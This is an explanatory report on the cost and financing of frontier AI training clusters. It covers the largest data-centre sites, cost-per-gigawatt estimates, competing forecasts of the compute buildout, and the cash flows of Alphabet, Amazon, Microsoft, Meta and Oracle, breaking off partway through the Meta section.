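# Which companies can pay for frontier AI training clusters, and how accurate forecasts of the compute buildout have been

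## What a frontier training cluster is and what it costs

A frontier training cluster is a set of AI chips networked to train one model, at or near the largest scale in use at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) build or rent such clusters because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing resources, the largest site in September 2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest in late November 2026 had nearly fifteen times as much and cost more than $40 billion. Whether sites can keep growing this fast through 2028, and who could pay for them, depends on company finances, chip supply, export rules, electricity and the pace of construction.

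### Chips, racks and power

Most AI chips are GPUs, which come mainly from Nvidia, or TPUs, which Google designs. Amazon has its own chip, Trainium. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. A large site also needs a substation, rows of backup generators and sometimes its own gas turbines.

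Companies and analysts usually state the size of a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), but the figure depends on what they count. Server power covers the machines that hold the chips. IT power adds the switches and management computers that tie the servers together. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. For Nvidia's GB200 generation, Epoch AI puts server power at 1.53 times the power of the GPUs alone, IT power at 1.14 times server power, and facility power at 1.4 times IT power. By these ratios, GPUs account for about 41 percent of the power such a site can draw. The ratio of facility power to IT power varies most, and Epoch's default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres at very large scale (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle).

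Power is a poor measure of computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Capacity is usually compared in H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a site's chips can perform by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. This unit doesn't account for differences in memory and networking, which also affect how fast a model trains.

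### Campus, cluster and training run

A training run is the computation that produces one model. Its size, called training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) performed. This is the product of the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain. A campus with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 30 percent of peak speed, would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations.

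Few campuses use every chip for one job. SpaceXAI filled Colossus 2, its campus in Memphis, in stages: a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 processors, a second of 110,000 newer GB300s, then at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which takes these counts from SpaceX's stock-market filing, lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's older site, Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

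Companies can also split a single training run across several campuses. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, called Colossus 1 the largest single coherent cluster, but set aside Google as the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Splitting a run lets a company use spare power at different sites, but adds network links that can fail. Epoch AI tentatively expected single-site training to remain the norm for about two years, since sites were growing fast enough to allow it.

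A ranking of campuses is only a rough ranking of clusters, because Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data centre, even if no network connects them. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is within about 10 km. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes an extreme case in Ohio, where Meta has put its chips in weatherproof tents, rented halls and conventional buildings along the length of a business park.

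### The largest sites in operation

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI ranked these five sites highest by IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about $47bn |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39.3bn |
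| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31.2bn |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | $25.6bn |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | about $24bn |

The costs of New Carlisle and Abilene come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the cost of Prometheus comes from Epoch's page on that site. The two rounded costs are based on Epoch's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

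Colossus 2 has only recently ranked above New Carlisle, and the order is uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. Epoch infers most of these numbers from permits, company statements and satellite pictures of cooling equipment. It reckons that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and Colossus 2 leads by a factor of only 1.2. The figures are for the power a site can draw, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that.

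Ranking the sites by computing power changes the order. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power and New Carlisle about 790. The figures differ because Epoch believes Abilene runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips and New Carlisle on Amazon's Trainium2. Better chips also explain why computing power has grown faster than IT power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for IT power has doubled every ten months.

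### Cost per gigawatt

The price of a site is capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its ordinary activity, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. A company that pays $38 billion for a site in one year has $38 billion less free cash flow that year, even though it spreads the cost over the life of the equipment when it reports profit. A lab that rents the same site usually has no such capex and pays rent out of operating cash flow, or out of money from investors if the business does not yet generate enough cash.

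Published estimates of the cost of a gigawatt run from about $30 billion to $60 billion. Much of the spread comes from whether the gigawatt refers to server power, IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Epoch's current estimate is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The difference reflects the change of unit, not a fall in prices, since dividing $44 billion by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, gives $38.6 billion. Dividing $38 billion by 1.3, Epoch's typical ratio of facility power to IT power in 2025, gives $29 billion per gigawatt of facility power, which Epoch rounds to $30 billion.

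*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt of facility power, based on a 200 MW campus. The campus uses 1.2 times as much power as its computers, which leaves 166.7 MW for the computers themselves. That is enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 generation at $4 million each. Networking and other equipment bring the cost of IT equipment to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion.

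| Cost in $bn | Per GW of server power | Per GW of IT power | Per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 44 | 38 | about 30 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 49 | 49 | 41 |

Per gigawatt of facility power, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is about $11 billion higher than Epoch's. Their headline figures, $41 billion and $44 billion respectively, are in different units. A little under $5 billion of the gap comes from the share of facility power that goes to servers, which is about 675 MW per gigawatt using Epoch's ratios and 833 MW in Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that cooling uses less power and that the racks use all the IT power, with none reserved for separate switches and management machines. More expensive hardware adds about $3 billion, because Van Nieuwerburgh uses $33.6 billion per gigawatt of servers and Epoch uses $30 billion. At least some of that difference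 reflects newer chips, since Epoch's cost model uses prices for the older GB200 racks. Buildings and power connections account for the remaining $3.5 billion or so.

Both hardware prices are uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft also gave $5.6 billion, but it calculated that figure by assuming that 70 percent of the campus's capacity held GPUs at $40 million per megawatt, so the match between the two drafts is weak confirmation. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com report on an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, provides a more independent estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, or $5.9 million for each GB200 rack with its share of the building and equipment. Those numbers imply about 169 kilowatts per rack, more than the 142 kilowatts that even a GB300 rack draws, so Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes cooling. If so, its estimate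 falls between the other two. Bernstein also calculated that Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29 percent of the total, or roughly $10 billion per gigawatt.

Nvidia had cited $50–60 billion per gigawatt, a figure Bernstein attributed to the company anticipating later, more expensive chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* offers some evidence of that increase, reporting an estimate by the server maker Foxconn that racks of the next generation, Vera Rubin, may cost $9.1 million each. Epoch uses the same price per watt for every generation because it found almost no trend in chip cost per watt. If Foxconn is right, Epoch's method will understate the cost of sites that open with Rubin chips.

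### What one training run costs

A site with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion at Epoch's price. Comparing that with the cost of a training run requires converting it to a yearly cost that repays the purchase price and gives investors a return while their money is tied up. The standard formula multiplies the purchase price by r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the asset in years.

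If the cost of capital is 9 percent and the chips last four years, the formula gives 0.309, so the $26 billion of servers and networking costs $8.0 billion a year. Buildings last longer, so Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.13 for them, and the $12 billion spent on them comes to about $1.6 billion a year. Running the site costs another $0.9 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Electricity is the largest part of that, at roughly $0.6 billion on Epoch's assumptions about price and use.

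| Life of the chips | Yearly cost of the site | Cost of 100 days on the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $10.5bn | $2.9bn |
| 5 years | $9.1bn | $2.5bn |
| 6 years | $8.3bn | $2.3bn |

Epoch AI's central estimate is $8.5 billion a year, rising to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The equipment's lifespan therefore matters far more than the electricity bill, which is only $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt even at Bernstein's higher price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

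On these numbers, the site costs 13 to 17 times as much as a 100-day run that occupies all of it. The run needs the chips for 100 days, but the buyer pays for four to six years of use, enough for 14 to 21 consecutive runs of that length. In practice, the owner or its tenants fill that time with experiments, training smaller models and answering users' requests, often simultaneously. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could already complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs each month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days OpenAI took to train GPT-4. The site's computing power has roughly doubled since then.

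The $2.3–2.9 billion understates the full cost of a model because it excludes salaries, data, the experiments and failed attempts before the final run, and, for a lab that rents, the cluster owner's profit. But a well-funded lab could raise that much for a single project. The $38 billion has to be provided up front by an owner with a large enough business or good enough credit, and that owner will want customers who keep paying long after any one run has finished.

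## Three views of what will limit the buildout

An owner with $38 billion to spend on a gigawatt of computers still needs chips, electricity and a builder. Forecasters disagree about whether money or one of these will run short first. The trend view is that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing at its long-run rate until about 2030. The financing view is that lenders and shareholders will stop funding the buildout before then. The delivery view is that power connections, construction and chip factories will limit the pace, however large the budget. The camps overlap, and Epoch AI has published leading arguments for both the trend and delivery views.

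### Compute stays on trend

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, makes the most detailed case for the trend view. Epoch noted that the training compute of leading models had grown about fourfold a year and that larger runs had consistently produced better models, which gave developers a reason to keep scaling. It then looked for physical limits that could prevent six more years of such growth, and estimated how large a run each would allow. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's training run, a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

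| Constraint | Epoch's estimate for 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | a minimum time for each batch of data | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

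A token is a fragment of text, or a comparable amount of image, audio or video. The latency limit exists because a model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model and between the chips. Epoch expected power to be the first limit on the buildout and chips the second.

Epoch's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 MW, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW. Epoch also projected that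 the power capacity of American data centres would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. A company with a third of the remaining 30 GW that put 80 percent of its share into one run would have about 8 GW, spread over many sites.

Whether 8 GW is enough depends heavily on how long the run lasts. Without the threefold increase in duration, the same run would need about 17 GW. Epoch AI has separately estimated that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that run length would reach a useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake the model before it is finished. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, an update that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, cited reports that frontier runs had already settled at about two months. Developers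 can compensate for shorter runs by using more chips, but this requires more power and money.

Chips looked less limiting in the 2024 analysis. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and in Epoch AI's median projection a single developer could devote about 100 million to training. The projection assumed GPU production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. The main limits on production were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the chip. Epoch AI still thought power was the more flexible constraint, because many companies can build gas or solar plants, often in under two years, whereas new chip factories need large investments and highly specialised labour.

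The 2024 analysis assessed what is feasible but left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. *AI in 2030* took up that question. It forecast that training compute would grow four to five times a year, with runs of about 10^29 operations by 2030 that draw roughly 10 GW on clusters costing around $200 billion. The leading developers' revenue had been growing about threefold a year. If that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, and investors would see evidence of a return at each stage before paying for the next. Existing spending plans matched the trend until 2028, but Epoch AI still called continued investment the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

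The forecast growth also becomes harder to sustain over time. Epoch expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the largest training run. In 2025 one such run occupied about 2.5 percent of the installed total. If runs stay the same length, that share rises to between 13 and 26 percent in 2028 and at least 40 percent by 2030. At fivefold growth, a single run in 2030 would need more chips than the world had installed.

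Up to 2028, the leading labs can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) put the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30 percent in 2025. OpenAI forecast internally that its capacity would rise from 1.9 GW in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Since newer chips do more computation per watt, Epoch expected the labs' computing power to grow roughly fourfold for another year.

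Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also lean towards the trend view. They cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. This is well short of the trend, since fivefold annual growth for five years would give about 3,000-fold. They judge that American power supply can probably support training runs on the scale of 10 GW, and that chip production is unlikely to stop further scaling "if investment is sustained". However, companies may cut their spending sharply if it fails to produce revenue.

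The trend view can be tested over the next few years. On Epoch's 2024 trend line, the largest training run reaches about 3 × 10^27 operations in 2027, 1.3 × 10^28 in 2028 and 2 × 10^29 in 2030. Colossus 2 at its present size could perform about 7.6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days if SpaceXAI used the whole site at 30 percent of peak speed, so the hardware for the 2027 figure already exists. The 2030 figure would take 26 times as much computing power, or a longer run.

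### Money gives out first

On the financing view, money will limit the buildout even if there are enough chips and power. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of the five hyperscalers would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they would have to fund any further increase from savings, lenders or shareholders. Lenders expect to be repaid from AI services revenue, but nobody knows how much there will be or when it will arrive. If it comes late, credit will become scarce and companies will cut back, even with chips and power still available.

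Each generation of models puts more money at risk. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the computing for a frontier training run cost about $500 million at the start of 2026, and projected that it would cost $1–10 billion for the next generation. Many businesses were struggling to put AI to use at the time.

The Information said in its introduction to a panel of data-centre executives that capital, rather than compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. It cited a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 GW by 2030, and put the investment needed at close to $7 trillion. The executives came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have no large older business to fund them. The claim fits companies like these better than it fits Alphabet or Microsoft.

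*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an internet forum, is more pessimistic. It argues that funding cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, training compute would grow three to four times more slowly, and matching the progress of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

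OpenAI's own plans have implied a milder slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's projected compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, into operations. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the paper's model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of software task that AI can complete. On OpenAI's projections, systems that succeed half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that experiments, and hence chips, limit the discovery of better algorithms, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more hardware.

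*Who pays for the AI revolution* (Brill, 2026) takes a more measured view. Brill heads North American investment-grade credit at Invesco, an asset manager that may hold the hyperscalers' bonds. Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027, then recover and turn positive by 2029. Their borrowing needs could start to decline in 2028. Until then, the pace of construction depends partly on whether investors keep buying their bonds. The main risk for those investors is that companies build infrastructure faster than demand grows.

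Brill argues that the hyperscalers' growing earnings make their debts less worrying. Their debts had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) had grown by $323 billion. Brill cites a projection that EBITDA will grow 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. However, EBITDA overstates the profitability of companies that buy large numbers of chips, because it excludes depreciation, which accounts for the cost of replacing the chips every few years.

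The recovery also depends on slower capex growth. That is hard to reconcile with the trend view, since Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the largest clusters had been rising 1.9-fold a year. Both forecasts can be right only if the largest clusters take a growing share of capex. Even Brill's favourable outcome could therefore leave the hyperscalers less money for everything else they build.

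Lenders can also slow some companies without stopping the rest. Brill reports that credit investors increasingly want quicker repayment, stronger lease terms and finished buildings instead of construction sites. Oracle has already had to pay a wider spread, the extra interest a borrower pays over government debt. Across the bond market, spreads remained below 0.8 percentage points in November 2026 despite the heavy borrowing.

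Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which is a favorable sign for lenders. Neither finding settles whether financing will become the limit in 2028 or 2029, when the sums will be larger and borrowers will have to make payments on today's loans from sales revenue.

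### Delivery sets the pace

The delivery view starts from the gap between the capacity companies announce and the capacity they open. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) presents a white paper by researchers at Oxford and at Marex, a financial firm that is active in commodity markets and funds the research. They argue that the media and the markets follow an "announcement curve", while actual capacity follows a slower and less even delivery curve. Prices of copper, transformers and electrical steel respond to projects that may open years late or never. Stephen Lezak, a co-author, calls the inflated part of the announced total "bragawatts".

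Some of the physical reasons appear in Epoch AI's own case for continued growth. In 2024 Epoch estimated that completing a transmission line takes about ten years, connecting a new American power plant to the grid takes five on average, and getting a large transformer delivered takes up to two. Operators respond by installing gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries on their own sites, according to the Oxford and Marex paper. On this view, a company with a larger budget can move up the queue, but it cannot quickly expand the grid.

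*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) gives a five-step argument that delays should get worse as clusters grow.

1. Nobody knows what a vastly larger cluster would earn, and a thousandfold increase in compute would probably cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore expand in stages.
2. Before paying for the next stage they wait to see what the last one earned, which they learn only after its products reach customers.
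3. How fast compute grows therefore depends on lead time, the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.
4. Larger projects depend on things that take longer to obtain.
5. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, so growth slows as clusters get bigger.

The fourth step rests on the following estimates.

| A lab's investment in compute | What the lab has to wait for | Lead time |
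|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rented GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | delivery of its own GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

In 2025 OpenAI had access to roughly $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to delay it to about 2035.

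Five years is a long delay for fewer than two tenfold increases, but it makes sense if investors decide again after each year's worth of growth, a 2.2-fold increase. Each step would then take about four months longer than the one before, and over the roughly five steps to a trillion dollars the extra time adds up to four to six years. Edelman and Ho also describe investors moving in tenfold stages, and with stages that large the same rule gives a delay of only one to three years. The case for a delay is therefore stronger than the case for a particular date.

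Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the effect could be smaller for several reasons. It applies to a lab's total compute, so the lab could keep increasing its largest training run fivefold a year for another year or two by giving that run a bigger share. Investors might learn to judge a model's earning power from tests before customers use it. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and SpaceXAI's builders finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Epoch AI (2025) later reported that even gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less to build.

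A deeper objection concerns the first two steps, which are about investors rather than construction. If companies order the next site before the last one has earned anything, the waits overlap instead of adding to each other. Lead times would still determine when the first very large sites open, but growth after that could continue at its old rate. The slowdown Edelman and Ho describe therefore requires both cautious investors and slow construction. The Oxford and Marex arguments depend only on slow construction, although Guy Wolf of Marex adds that weak demand could leave finished sites half-used.

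Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how far expectations can shift. In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected a cluster of more than 1.5 GW there in late 2029 or 2030, which implied a lead time of four to five years. *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled* (Cottier, 2026) lists Hyperion among the sites due for completion in late 2027 or early 2028. That date implies a lead time of roughly two to three years, which matches Edelman and Ho's general estimate for a very large data centre. The two dates may, however, refer to different phases of the campus.

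### What would settle the disagreement

The first question is whether the companies can pay, and 2027 should help answer it because Brill expects free cash flow to be lowest then. It would support the financing view if a hyperscaler canceled orders that its suppliers were ready to fill, or if spreads widened for the whole sector and not just for Oracle. It would support the trend view if capex kept rising through the year and the hyperscalers still borrowed on similar terms. It would support the delivery view if a company spent its full budget but opened less capacity than it planned.

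It is harder to tell from sales alone whether there will be enough chips, because a shortage of chips and a shortage of money both reduce the number that companies install. Long waiting lists and rising prices for memory or packaging mean that buyers have money but suppliers cannot keep up, while unsold chips and falling rents for computing time mean that money or demand has weakened. The trend view assumes that neither happens on a large scale. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth continues near that rate and the leading labs take a rising share, that would be enough to keep the largest training runs on trend until 2028. American export controls also limit Chinese companies, so the answer for them may differ.

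The dates when sites open will help test these views. Cottier expected no data centre to exceed Colossus 2 by a meaningful margin until the second half of 2027. Growth would then return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when Hyperion and QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, are completed. The absence of a much larger site in the first half of 2027 would therefore be consistent with the trend view. If the two sites slip into 2029 while their chips sit in warehouses, the delivery view will have been right about the main constraint. A cancelled site is ambiguous evidence until it is clear whether another customer took over the land and the power connection. If one did, the original buyer probably lacked money or demand, since someone else still wanted the site.

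These forecasts differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. Epoch claimed in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible, which could still be true if investors lose interest and nobody attempts one. Its extrapolation of actual training runs is easier to test, because each year's largest model can be compared with the trend. The lead-time argument can also be tested, because it implies that growth in a lab's total compute will slow from the 2.2-fold a year that OpenAI had reached in 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so the slowdown has yet to appear in the labs' spending.

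## Which technology companies can pay from their own business

For years, the five hyperscalers paid for nearly everything they built with money from advertising, software and cloud services. In 2026 capex overtook operating cash flow at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, as it already had at Oracle. The larger companies could each still pay for a big site from their own cash, but Alphabet, Amazon and Meta cannot pay for everything they now plan to build that way.

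### A test for one site

At Epoch AI's prices, a site with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion to build, or $8.5 billion a year over its life. A 5 GW site, about four times the size of Colossus 2, would cost $190 billion, or $42.5 billion a year.

A company can comfortably afford a site if its operating cash flow covers that yearly cost and still leaves room for the rest of its capex. Otherwise, it has to draw on savings or raise money, and its credit rating largely determines its borrowing costs. The purchase price also matters because suppliers want payment during construction. Building a 5 GW site over three years would require payments of about $63 billion a year.

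Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each held about $80 billion to $130 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, according to their accounts. With these savings alone, each company could buy two or three 1 GW sites, but not a 5 GW site.

### The accounts in 2026

The figures below are in billions of dollars and refer to calendar years unless marked.

| Company | 2025 capex | 2026 capex | 2027 capex | Latest operating cash flow | Free cash flow, same period | Leases in capex | S&P rating |
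|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 91 | 195–205 (plan) | 300 (press report) | 179.5 (year to September 2026) | 19.7 | no | AA+ (end of 2025) |
| Amazon | 128 | 220 (plan) | over 300 (market expectation) | 168.3 (year to September 2026) | −42.4 | no | AA |
| Microsoft | 118 | 170–190 (estimates) | – | 160 (calendar 2025) | 42 | finance leases, at full value | AAA (end of 2025) |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 (plan) | over 225 (S&P forecast) | 32.8 (July to September 2026) | −2.1 | repayments on finance leases | AA−, negative outlook |
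| Oracle | 21 (fiscal year to May 2025) | 55.7 (fiscal year to May 2026) | – | 32 (fiscal year to May 2026) | −23.7 | no | BBB− |

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so its 2025 figures are the sum of four quarterly reports. Its free cash flow here is operating cash flow minus capex. This understates Microsoft's free cash flow because its capex includes the full value of assets under finance leases when the leases begin, although it pays the rent over many years. Finance leases are rental contracts so long that accountants treat the asset as the tenant's own. Meta counts only the lease debt it repays in the period. Alphabet and Amazon count only cash purchases, so their capex doesn't show how much capacity they rent.

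### Alphabet

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since the company went public in 2004 (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). The shortfall was $5.9 billion that quarter and $9.1 billion in the third. Capital expenditure had more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

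Capex only partly explains Alphabet's cash shortfall. Operating cash flow fell 13 percent from a year earlier, to $42.3 billion, even though operating income rose 30 percent. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, tax payments and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion. Without them, operating cash flow would have been $59.7 billion, $8 billion more than capex. Inventory alone had risen from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion, possibly because Alphabet has begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies. If so, Alphabet will recover some of that cash when customers pay.

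The relief would be temporary, since Alphabet must spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives a spending figure of $300 billion for 2027, though finance chief Anat Ashkenazi has put off the details. Alphabet's operating cash flow grew 13 percent in the first nine months of 2026. If it grew another 13 percent over the next year, it would reach about $203 billion, and Alphabet would need to find nearly $100 billion elsewhere.

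Alphabet has so far raised money well before needing it. In the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, together more than four times the quarter's shortfall. In June it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale, of which the investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion. But Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, about six times its latest yearly operating cash flow. The commitments extend past 2031, and some probably overlap with Alphabet's planned capex.

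### Amazon

Amazon spends more than any of the others and has the largest shortfall. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the twelve months to September, up 29 percent. Its purchases of property and equipment, after subtracting proceeds from asset sales and incentives, exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion. A year earlier, it had a surplus of $14.8 billion.

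Amazon said in February that it would spend $200 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and raised the figure to $220 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call, reports that Amazon expects spending to rise significantly in 2027 and that chief executive Andy Jassy told investors the company could fund its plans.

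Jassy bases his case on the growth of AWS. In the third quarter, AWS's sales rose 39 percent to $46 billion, and it had $578 billion of unfilled orders, about three years of sales at the current rate. Jassy expects sales to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would take them from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion.

Even with that growth, Amazon's operating cash flow may not cover its capex soon. The market expects capex to exceed $300 billion in 2027, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), an article on technology companies' credit from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Another 29 percent rise in operating cash flow would bring it to only about $217 billion. Amazon is borrowing to cover the difference. It launched a bond sale of up to $25 billion in July, issued its first sterling bond in September, and then announced a borrowing arrangement of up to $80 billion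 secured on the hardware it buys.

### Microsoft

Microsoft entered 2026 in a stronger position than Amazon. In calendar 2025, it generated about $160 billion of operating cash flow and had $118 billion of capex, including leases. But in its fiscal second quarter (October to December 2025), its capex of $37.5 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion, according to CTech's *AI is transforming Big Tech from software giants into infrastructure companies*, which carries a Reuters analysis from July 2026. That capex includes finance leases, so Microsoft did not have to pay all of it in that quarter.

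In July analysts expected Microsoft's capex in calendar 2026 to exceed $190 billion, while a Fortune report in October put the planned amount at about $170 billion. Microsoft's operating cash flow would have to grow between 6 and 19 percent from its 2025 level to cover those amounts. That growth is achievable because its AI business had passed $37 billion in yearly revenue. If its capex doesn't jump again, Microsoft has the best chance of the five companies of paying for its 2026 capex without outside money.

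### Meta

Meta had a small cash shortfall in the third quarter. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports capex of $34.9 billion and free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta also raised the lower end of its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion, to $135 billion, and left the upper end at $145 billion.

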